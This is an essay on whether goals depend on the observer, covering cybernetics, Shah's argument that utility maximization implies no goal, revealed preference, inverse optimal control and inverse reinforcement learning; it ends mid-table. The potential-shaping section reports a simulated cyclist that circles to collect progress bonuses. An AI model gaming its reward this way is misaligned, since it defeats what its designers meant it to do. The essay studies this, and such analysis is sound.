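A second-order cyberneticist might not mind if the view is a tautology. Von Foerster opened his 1979 talk with Maturana's proposition "Anything said is said by an observer" and quoted West Churchman's remark that people would be surprised how much a tautology can convey. A better reply is that the two meanings of "stable" are the same. A thermostat holds a temperature constant while the weather varies, and a person who recognizes a yacht from several angles holds the yacht constant while its appearance varies. In both cases, something stays the same by a standard that somebody has to choose.

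This reply is probably right about the standards. But the thermostat itself keeps the temperature constant, whereas the person recognizes the yacht. It would be strange to credit the yacht with a goal because of what happens in that person's head.

A narrower idea of stability would avoid the problem. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which is a condition that a system returns to after disturbances while energy keeps flowing through it. A pendulum coming to rest has no goal in this sense, and being recognizable is not enough to have one. A candle flame that recovers its shape after a draught might qualify, so this definition may still be broader than most people would like.

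### Whether attributing a goal makes it one

Even if an observer must attribute a goal to every system, it does not follow that the observer makes it a goal. Somebody has to count an oak's rings or keep a record before anyone can tell us that it is 80 years old, but the counting does not make the oak 80. Step 8 needs a reason to think that goals differ from ages in this respect.

In Glanville's example of a yacht, a buoy becomes a goal only when somebody steers for it. Glanville says that the helmsman is an observer too, who "has to decide that the goal is a goal". This seems right, but it does not let a spectator on the shore decide the yacht's goal. If the helmsman is steering for the buoy and the spectator thinks the yacht is heading for the pier, the spectator is wrong. Glanville conflates the two when he says that the helmsman is "just like us" in defining the system and its goal. In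 von Foerster's terms, the helmsman stipulates his own purpose, while the spectator stipulates somebody else's. The argument concerns spectators, but its plausibility seems to come from the helmsman's case.

Glanville's later paper also states the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. One note in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* says that the observer generates the sense of purpose and that it is not part of the system. The next note, about an observer inside the system, says that the argument neither denies nor confirms that there is a goal, only that "we can never know". If there may be a goal that nobody can know about, its existence can't depend on someone having ascribed it. The notes are consistent if they mean that the observer creates an impression of purpose, which may or may not have a purpose behind it, but this is weaker than step 8.

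A second-order cyberneticist would probably reject the contrast between making a goal and finding one. Von Foerster considered objectivity, the demand that the observer's properties stay out of the description, to be nonsense, because an observer needs certain properties to describe anything at all. He did not adopt subjectivity instead, because he thought the negation of a nonsensical claim was also nonsense. On this view, asking what goal the yacht has apart from any observer means asking for a description that nobody gives.

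That position is consistent, but it applies just as well to the yacht's length and the oak's age. It gives no reason to think that goals are less real than lengths, though people usually take the observer argument to show that they are. Von Foerster gave an example in which the observer seems to contribute more. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, he said, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting. Ascribing a goal doesn't generally seem to be like that. Someone who says that a thermostat is keeping the room at 20 °C tells us that the heating will come on if we open the windows on a cold day.

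### How the choice of boundary changes the goal

The observer view is much better at explaining why two careful people can name different goals for the same equipment. Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, pointed out that a thermostat controls the heating, but the heating also makes the thermostat switch. Which of them is the controller, he wrote, "depends on a point of view".

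For example, suppose a switch turns a boiler on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. Two observers agree about every temperature and about when the switch goes on and off, but they draw the system's boundary differently. One treats the switch and the boiler as the system and the room as its surroundings, so the system's goal appears to be keeping the room at about 20 °C. The other treats the boiler and the room as the system, with the switch outside it. This system warms up when the switch is on until the switch goes off, and cools down when the switch is off until it goes on, so its goal appears to be reversing the switch.

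A wider boundary can make the goal disappear. Glanville argued that an observer sees a goal only by keeping it separate from the system, since a goal inside the system is no longer visible from outside. If we draw one boundary around both the yacht and the buoy, the system's two parts get closer together, but the system has nothing outside it to aim at.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends this point to agency as a whole. It lists four properties that an agent must have, including a boundary separating it from its surroundings, and argues that we can't decide whether a system has any of them without making an arbitrary commitment. It calls the set of these commitments a reference frame. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure.

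Neither paper's conclusion implies that goals are up to the observer. A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds. Similarly, once our two observers have stated their boundaries, each can confirm what the other says. *Von Foerster's ideas*, a critical commentary, makes the same point about systems in general. It says that observers can abstract countless systems from one thing, but someone still has to verify that the thing behaves as described.

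The observers can also discover an asymmetry that neither of them supplied. A more powerful boiler warms the room faster, but the temperature still stays between about 19 and 21 °C. Raising both switching points by 3 degrees makes the room about 3 degrees warmer. So although the switch and the boiler affect each other, the switch fixes the temperature and the boiler mostly fixes how quickly the room reaches it. Glanville's claim that the two share control, and that neither is really the controller, leaves out this difference.

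How much freedom the observer has therefore matters a great deal. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that observers choose which variables make up a system so that a goal emerges. It also raises the question of why goal-directed behavior should interest anyone if observers are free to define the agent to get the result they want. An observer who can redraw the system's boundary after every surprise will probably always find some goal, but one who has to choose the boundary in advance can be mistaken. For example, if the room climbs to 30 °C with the switching points still at 19 and 21 °C, the switch and the boiler are not keeping it at 20 °C, regardless of who is observing.

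## The view that maximizing some utility function is no sign of a goal

An observer who has fixed a system's boundary must still choose a utility function, and has even more freedom in that choice. Whatever the system does, it maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to its actual history and 0 to every other history. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that maximizing a utility function is no sign of a goal. Most of his critics accepted the mathematics but disagreed about what follows from it.

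### A reward function for every policy

The earlier list of 27 goals for the corridor, each of which rewards the presses of one policy, works in a similar way. The corridor device's goal on that list gives 1 for each press that its program specifies and 0 for any other press. The recorded policy (Right, Right, Stay) earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 from any cell. A device that presses a different button once and then returns to the program gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the recorded policy is the only optimal policy.

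An even simpler utility function gives every history the same number, which makes every policy optimal. The reward for programmed presses is more specific, because it makes the actual policy the only optimal one.

This reward function needs a small change if a run can end. Suppose that pressing Stay in cell 3 switches the device off. From cell 3, the recorded policy collects 1 and then nothing. A device that kept stepping Left out of cell 3 and Right back would collect 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + …, or about 4.7, so the recorded policy would no longer be optimal. We can fix this by giving a reward of −1 for each wrong press instead of 1 for each right one. The recorded policy then scores 0, and every other policy scores less from at least one cell.

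### Shah's twitching robot

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) responds to an argument about very capable AI systems. That argument builds on coherence arguments, which show that an agent can be led into pointless losses if its preferences don't fit the maximization of *expected utility* (the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In a common example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer in the same place. A system much more intelligent than people would presumably avoid any such loss that people could spot, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Many people thought that such maximizers would be dangerous.

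Shah objected that the danger comes from pursuing goals, and that an agent can maximize expected utility without having any. He gave three examples of agents without goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly chosen policy. Each maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and nobody can exploit any of them. Shah called being a maximizer "a vacuous constraint" because all behavior satisfies it. It therefore can't imply that an agent is goal-directed, since only some behavior is.

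The argument is valid, and we have just proved its first premise. The second premise rests on intuition, as Shah acknowledged, because he had no formal definition of goal-directed behavior. Someone could reject it by saying that the robot's goal is to twitch exactly as it does, but then any behavior would count as having a goal, just as any behavior maximizes some utility function.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms ranks them by expected utility. One axiom is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Preferences can break these axioms, so the theorem isn't empty. Shah's argument is consistent with it, because the theorem starts from preferences and an observer has only behavior. If the world is deterministic, the observer sees no lotteries, only the one history that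 happened. Ranking that history above all others can't produce an intransitive preference. Shah has since agreed that the claim that a system maximizes some utility function is not vacuous for someone who also knows what the system would have done in other circumstances.

### Replies from Fernandez and Grace

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed the connection between maximizing and having a goal. The robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing how the robot will twitch. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and looks for the twitch with the right consequences. A chess program's moves, however, are far easier to predict by asking which move would win than by working through the code by hand. Fernandez proposed that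 a system seems goal-directed to us when our best way of predicting it is to model it as maximizing expected utility.

Shah replied that he had made a similar suggestion himself, but that it wouldn't support the argument about danger. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals. That may well be the best model they have, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. So on Fernandez's first account, whether something seems goal-directed depends partly on how much the observer knows.

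*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) raises two objections to Shah's argument. First, the argument is about logical implication, whereas predicting what future systems will be like requires probabilities. Coherence could make some behavior much more likely than other behavior without excluding any. Second, an observer who can describe a system's behavior as coherent hasn't shown that the system is coherent, because that depends on its actual preferences and beliefs.

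One of her examples is a shopping assistant, Assistant-Bot. It offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6, more than the original price, for a membership that no longer covers mornings. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose that internally it favors having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs these inconsistently from one deal to the next. Then it has wasted money by its own standards, and if it can detect and correct the inconsistency, it has a reason to do so.

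It isn't obvious that "preference" means anything here apart from behavior, so Grace described two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. The other couple disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

The example supports Grace's claim that the same behavior can come from different motives, but it doesn't help an observer infer a goal from the behavior. To tell the cars apart, someone has to listen at the window or wait for one to leave. The pressure toward coherence may also be weak. Grace noted that people still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox, a problem about gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior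 of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary she wrote soon afterwards, adds that the pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the problem, cares enough about the loss and can alter its own preferences.

In the online discussion of Grace's essay, Shah said that she had misidentified his target. He thought the argument for coherence worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He denied that intelligence alone shows that an agent cares about anything. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly (having some drive toward something at least sometimes) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence might take an agent from weak goals to strong ones, but the weak goals have to come from something else. Shah agreed, and little of their original disagreement remained.

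Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was less satisfied because he thought nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility internally. In his view, when Grace tried to say what counts as a preference, she fell back on a tendency to produce certain behavior. He compared utility to a character's health points in a computer game. People do die if they take enough damage, and one could prove theorems about health points, such as "more is always better", but doctors can't learn much about a liver from its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that good triage must use something like health points would be a great advance. Ngo granted that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it wouldn't help them design an artificial liver. Similarly, a utility function may summarize someone's choices well without describing anything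 that produces them.

### States, histories and the traveller

Ngo (2019) had earlier argued, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, that how empty the claim is depends on whether the utility function ranges over states of the world at one moment or over whole histories. If it ranges over histories, the traveller who goes round in a circle has done nothing wrong, since she may prefer histories in which she makes the trip, as tourists do.

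If only states count and she could have stayed in San Francisco for free, she seems to have wasted $150. But no coherence theorem requires utility to range over states, and Ngo thought the restriction excludes sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In the last of those years, there may be no record of whether anyone read it in the first, so it may be impossible to tell from any single state of the world whether she succeeded. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

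Even restricting the utility function to states rules out no behavior if the states are detailed enough. The traveller comes back slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip, so she never returns to exactly the same state. We can call her inconsistent only if we decide that these differences don't matter. Ngo later said that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still stood by the broad argument.

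### Two purchases that no ordinary utility function fits

On Monday, tea costs $1 a unit and coffee costs $2, and a shopper buys 1 unit of tea and 2 of coffee. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 units of tea and 1 of coffee. She spends $5 each day.

On each day the other day's bundle would have cost $4. On Monday, for example, she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining dollar on a third unit of tea, giving (3, 1). If her utility function U depends only on quantities and rises with them, her choice on Monday implies

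U(1, 2) ≥ U(3, 1) > U(2, 1).

By the same reasoning, on Tuesday she could have had (1, 3), so

U(2, 1) ≥ U(1, 3) > U(1, 2).

These can't both be true. No utility function of this kind fits the two purchases.

If we let utility depend on prices too, one does fit. Let x₁ and x₂ be the quantities of tea and coffee and p₁ and p₂ their prices, and let

U = p₁² ln x₁ + p₂² ln x₂.

A shopper who maximizes this function divides her money between the goods in proportion to the squares of their prices. On Monday that ratio is 1 to 4, so she spends $1 on tea and $4 on coffee, which buys exactly (1, 2). On Tuesday she spends $4 on tea and $1 on coffee. At any given prices, she still prefers more of each good to less. The function could describe someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality.

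In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when a list of purchases fits a utility function that depends only on the quantities bought. A shopper *reveals a preference* for the bundle she buys over any bundle that would have cost no more. Afriat's condition forbids certain cycles in these preferences. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, she must never buy B when A costs less. *Afriat's theorem* is that a finite list of purchases meets this condition if and only if it fits some utility function under which she could always do at least a little better by spending more.

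The proof turns the purchases into inequalities. Let the shopper buy bundle xₜ at prices pₜ on day t, and write pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The difficult step is to show that when there are no forbidden cycles, we can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Define U(x) as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all the days. Each of these expressions rises with quantity, so U does too. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = uₜ, and any bundle that costs no more than xₜ on day t has a U of at most uₜ, so each purchase maximizes U among the bundles the shopper could afford. For the tea and coffee, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

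The U in this proof is also concave, which roughly means that extra units are worth less and less. So if any utility function of the permitted kind fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too. Requiring concavity therefore adds no content, because no such list could show that the shopper lacks diminishing returns.

Afriat's test also excludes little when there are only two purchases. Suppose someone spends $5 each day but picks a point on each budget line at random. He fails only if he buys more than 5/3 units of coffee on Monday, out of a possible 2.5, and more than 5/3 units of tea on Tuesday. Each has a probability of 1/3, so he fails one time in nine. If prices stay the same and he just has more to spend on Tuesday, he can't fail. Someone choosing at random is usually less likely to pass when there are more purchases and prices vary more.

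The test also assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same. If she had guests on Monday who drank only coffee, her purchases may have been sensible. An economist could allow for this by letting utility depend on the day, but if her tastes can change with every purchase, the test again rules out no pattern of purchases.

### Kalman's controllers

Engineers ask a similar question about control systems in *inverse optimal control*, which *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) defines as finding the performance index that makes a given control law optimal. Rudolf Kalman posed the linear version in his 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), he concluded that some feedback laws that stabilize a linear system aren't optimal for any meaningful cost, which here is one that adds a penalty on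 the squared deviation to a penalty on the squared control effort.

A system with one variable shows why. Let x be the deviation from the desired value and u the control, and suppose dx/dt = x + u, so a deviation grows without control. The controller sets u = −kx for some constant k. Then dx/dt = (1 − k)x, and the deviation decays to zero whenever k is greater than 1. If x starts at 1, the totals over all future time are as follows.

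| k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A controller with k = 1.5 does worse than one with k = 2 on both deviation and effort, because it corrects the deviation more slowly and so has to keep correcting it for longer. It therefore can't minimize any cost that penalizes effort and doesn't reward deviation. If the cost is qx² + u² at each moment, the best choice is k = 1 + √(1 + q), which is below 2 only if q is negative. Kalman's general condition for a stabilizing controller with one input to minimize such a cost is roughly that the feedback must not amplify disturbances of any frequency. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for controllers that vary over a limited period.

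The controller with k = 1.5, however, is goal-directed by the standard of negative feedback, because it measures the deviation and reduces it to zero. So under this restriction, a system can seek a goal without being a maximizer, which is the reverse of Shah's case.

It also takes very little to make the claim empty again. If we allow the cost to include the product of x and u, we can choose

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x².

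This cost is 0 if the controller does what it actually does, and positive otherwise. It is another form of the reward for programmed presses.

### Tasks that no reward for single steps expresses

Reward functions in the corridor are also restricted, since they can depend only on a single step. David Abel and colleagues studied this restriction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no single-step reward function can express. They also gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists.

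For example, suppose somebody wants the device to press the same button in every cell and doesn't mind which. Three of the 27 policies are acceptable, but no reward function makes those three optimal and the other 24 worse. A reward function that makes all three optimal must make Left, Stay and Right equally good in cell 1, and likewise in cells 2 and 3. Any combination of presses is then optimal, including unacceptable ones such as Left in cell 1 and Right in cell 2.

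This is compatible with every policy having its own reward function. We can reward always pressing Left, or always pressing Right, but not the more general aim of being consistent. Rewards for single steps are also limited when behavior depends on memory. If a device goes left on its first visit to cell 2 and right on its second, such a reward can make this optimal only by making both presses equally good there, so always going left would be optimal too. A utility function over histories can express both cases, for the same reason that it can fit any behavior.

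### Sen and Boland on a hypothesis that nobody can refute

Economists had already argued about whether it matters that some version of the maximization hypothesis fits everything. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected to defining people's preferences by their choices and then defining their utility, or even their welfare, by those preferences. An egoist and an altruist both maximize their own utility in what he called "this enchanted world of definitions", and only inconsistent choices could show that someone does not.

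Sen objected that the definitions obscure a difference between motives. By *sympathy* he meant feeling worse because other people suffer, and by *commitment* he meant acting against a wrong even though doing so leaves one worse off than one could have been. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second points out that he has it. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, because he thought it right. A utility function that only records the choice of the small apple doesn't distinguish between these motives.

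Lawrence Boland defended economists in *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981). He read the hypothesis as the claim that every decision-maker maximizes something. Observers can't verify it, because they would have to check every decision-maker, and they can't refute it, because failing to find what someone maximizes doesn't prove that they maximize nothing. Boland denied that this makes it a tautology, because he thought it could be false even though nobody could show that it was. He also thought that economists treat it as a starting point for research, not as something to test.

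That is a reasonable defense of looking for what people maximize, but whether the hypothesis could be false depends on what counts as "something". If any utility function counts, the hypothesis can't be false, because every decision-maker maximizes the function that assigns 1 to what they do and 0 to everything else. If the "something" has to guide their choices, Boland may be right that the hypothesis could be false, but then a function written to match the choices is no evidence for it.

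Shah's conclusion therefore holds for the bare claim that a system maximizes some utility function, which is uninformative because it is true of every system. It doesn't hold for claims that limit what utility may depend on. The tea and coffee purchases refute the claim that the shopper maximizes a fixed function of quantities. If utility could depend on prices in any way, some function would fit any purchase, but the particular function with squared prices makes new predictions. If tea costs $1 and coffee $3, it implies that she will spend $4.50 of her $5 on coffee, which the shop can check.

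## What the behavior of a perfect maximizer leaves open

Suppose a system maximizes the total of some reward function and never makes a mistake. An observer knows this, and also knows the system's whole policy, its environment and its discount factor. Nobody has this much information about a person or an animal. But if the observer still can't tell what the reward function is, the reason can't be missing records or errors by the system.

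Computer scientists call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. It means inferring a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested that a machine could use it to acquire a skill from demonstrations, and a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is maximizing.

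### The rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They assumed finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state the agent is in. To keep the notation short, we relabel the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action 1. The symbols are:

- R is a column of numbers, the reward in each state.
- P₁ is a table of probabilities. Its row for a state gives the chance of each next state if the agent takes action 1 there.
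- Pₐ is the same table for some other action a.
- γ is the discount factor.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.

The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, derives the condition by comparing one action with another. Let V be the column of totals that the policy collects from each state. Each total is the reward now plus the discounted average of the totals from the next state, so V = R + γP₁V and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. If the agent takes action a once and then returns to its policy, the average total from the next state is PₐV. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so action 1 is at least as good as a exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV.

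For the corridor, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards for a step that ends in cell 1, 2 or 3. (Paying the device for arriving in a cell rather than for being there only changes when the counting starts.) Counting from its arrival in a cell, the device with the recorded policy collects

v₃ = 10r₃, v₂ = r₂ + 9r₃ and v₁ = r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 8.1r₃.

The policy is optimal if every press leads to the best cell within reach, which requires v₃ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₁. That simplifies to

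r₃ ≥ r₂ and 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃ ≥ r₁.

The rewards (0, 0, 1) for cells 1, 2 and 3 meet both conditions and describe the goal of being in cell 3. The rewards (0, 1, 2) also meet them and describe the goal of being as far to the right as possible. So do the rewards (5, 0, 10), which describe a quite different goal, with cell 1 worth half as much as cell 3 and cell 2 worth nothing. Staying in cell 1 forever would earn the device 50, but crossing to cell 3 earns 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it leaves.

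A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior because it makes every policy optimal, as does the utility function that gives every history the same number. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that people who use these methods want a reward that also contains information about the task and clearly separates the policies they want from those they don't.

If somebody picks r₁, r₂ and r₃ independently and at random between 0 and 1, the result fits the recorded policy with a probability of 19/60, or about 32 percent. So the condition still excludes roughly two thirds of these goals, though it leaves infinitely many.

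Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. For the corridor, we can restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, compare the recorded press in each cell with the next best, and add up the differences. The largest sum comes from (0, 0, 1), which is the obvious answer. But the method gives this answer for every device that presses these buttons, including one whose rewards really are (5, 0, 10). The resulting goal is convenient, but we would need some other reason to think that the device has it.

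### Potential shaping

Some of the rewards that fit a policy are related in a way that doesn't depend on the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell discovered this while studying how to train machines faster, and reported it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). When a goal is far away, a learning program may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so engineers give it extra rewards for making progress. But the program may then learn to collect the extra rewards instead of reaching the goal.

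Klassen (2016), a lecture also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of this from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, each step forward adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, a rider who goes back and forth forever gets more total reward than one who reaches the goal.

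The solution is to take the bonus back when the rider retreats. Slides from Brown University (2024) express this as a requirement that the bonuses add up to zero around every closed loop. Ng, Harada and Russell achieved it by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adding to the reward for a step from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this can't change the best policy, let an agent start in s₀ and pass through s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added terms is

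[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. After n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. So whatever the agent does, its total changes by −Φ(s₀), which it can't influence because s₀ is where it starts. If one policy was better than another before the change, it is still better by the same amount.

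For example, suppose the corridor device earns 1 for each step that ends in cell 3. We give cell 2 a potential of 5 and the other cells a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

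The recorded policy is still optimal under the reward in the last column, though someone who saw only that column would probably guess that the device wants to visit the middle cell and is heavily penalized for going from there to cell 3. Starting in cell 2, the device gets −4 for moving to cell 3 and then 1 a step forever, for a total of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. If it presses Stay first, it gets −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, and if it presses Left first, it gets −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. With the original reward these totals were 10, 9 and 8.1, so each has fallen by 5. The totals from cells 1 and 3 haven't changed.

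Suppose instead that the potential of each cell is the best total the device can get from it under the original reward, which is 9 for cell 1 and 10 for cells 2 and 3. The shaped reward is then 0 for every optimal press. In cell 1, the device gets −0.9 for Left or Stay. In cell 2 it gets −1.9 for Left and −1 for Stay, and in cell 3 it gets −1 for Left. The goal of reaching cell 3 has become a list of penalties for pressing the wrong buttons, much like the utility functions that fit any behavior in Shah's argument about the twitching robot. Klassen mentions this choice of potential because it makes learning easy, since the program no longer has to look ahead. For an observer, it means that even a sensible goal has an equivalent that only specifies what to do in each cell.

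Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is certain to preserve the best policy if we assume nothing about the environment. Other changes can still preserve it in a particular environment. For instance, no combination of scaling and shaping turns (0, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 10), and the two rewards have the same best policy only because the corridor is short. If seven cells with zero reward separated the ends, a device with the second reward would earn only about 48 by crossing, compared with 50 by staying on the left.

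One could object that shaping doesn't produce a different goal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix a utility function completely, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the preferences the same. For a device that starts in a given cell, potential shaping adds the same constant to the discounted total of every history. So if a goal is a utility function over whole histories, the original and shaped rewards represent the same goal, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can represent the same temperature. That seems right as long as the discount factor stays the same. The objection doesn't apply to (5, 0, 10), under which staying in cell 1 is better than staying in cell 2, whereas the two are equally good under (0, 0, 1).

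### The same rewards with a different discount factor

The discount factor can change while the device's goal stays the same. It may represent the chance that the device keeps working after each step, so 0.9 means a 10 percent risk of breakdown. If the device wears out until this risk is 50 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.5.

With the original reward, the device still goes to cell 3. From cell 2 it can get 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 by going right at once, but only 1 if it waits a step first. Now suppose its rewards are the shaped numbers in the table. If it acts optimally after the first press, each first press yields the following total.

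| Starting cell | Left first | Stay first | Right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The best policy is to press Right in cell 1, Stay in cell 2 and Left in cell 3. The device goes to the middle cell and stays there.

This happens because the added terms no longer cancel. Arriving in cell 2 adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. The following step subtracts 5, whether the device stays or leaves, but at a discount factor of 0.5 that loss counts as only 2.5. The difference of 2 acts as a reward for each arrival in cell 2, and it exceeds the reward of 1 for arriving in cell 3. The switch occurs at a discount factor of 0.7, where the difference is exactly 1.

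So two devices that behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9 can behave differently at 0.5, and an observer who knows only the policy at 0.9 can't tell whether they will. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use this fact in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, where observing behavior under the same reward but with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can reduce the ambiguity.

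### What mistakes reveal

A perfect maximizer never takes the second-best action, so its behavior doesn't reveal all of its preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compared data from such an agent with data from agents that sometimes take second-best actions, and with several other kinds of data. For each kind, they worked out which changes to a reward function would leave the data exactly the same and therefore couldn't be detected from any amount of it.

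One of their agents is *Boltzmann-rational*. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward it would get by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliable the agent is, so a high β makes mistakes rare. The more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it.

We can use this to compare the rewards (0, 0, 1) with (0.5, 0, 1), which is a tenth of (5, 0, 10). A perfect maximizer in cell 2 presses Right in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational device with β = 1 presses Left, Stay and Right with these probabilities:

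| Rewards | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 15% | 23% | 62% |

Going left is a smaller mistake if cell 1 gives some reward, so the second device goes left more often. An observer with enough records could therefore tell the two devices apart.

The observer still couldn't detect potential shaping, because it lowers the totals for all three presses in a cell by the same amount and so doesn't affect their relative probabilities. If each press in each cell can have its own reward, the observer has nine numbers to find. The probabilities in a cell fix only the two differences among its three presses, or six differences in all, which leaves three unknowns, corresponding to the potentials of the three cells. But if the observer can assume that rewards depend only on where a step ends, that assumption rules out all shaping except adding the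 same constant to r₁, r₂ and r₃.

The result also requires the observer to know β, because a device with twice the rewards and half the β presses the buttons with the same probabilities.

Another ambiguity arises when an action can have more than one result. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that pressing Right in cell 2 moves the device to cell 3 half the time and leaves it in place the other half. The reward could be 1 for moving and 0 for slipping, or −20 for moving and 21 for slipping. Both average 0.5, so an agent that maximizes its average total reward behaves the same way under either. Its behavior therefore can't show whether moving or slipping has the higher reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that neither Ng and Russell nor Cao and colleagues found this ambiguity, because they didn't let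 the reward depend on the state that follows.

### Asking someone to compare histories

An observer can show a person two histories and ask which is better, instead of watching an agent choose. Computer scientists call these histories *trajectories*. Skalse and colleagues included several versions of this comparison. In the noisy version, the person usually prefers the history with the higher total but makes mistakes, more often when the totals are close. The table gives their results for an observer who has unlimited data and knows how the data arose.

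| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
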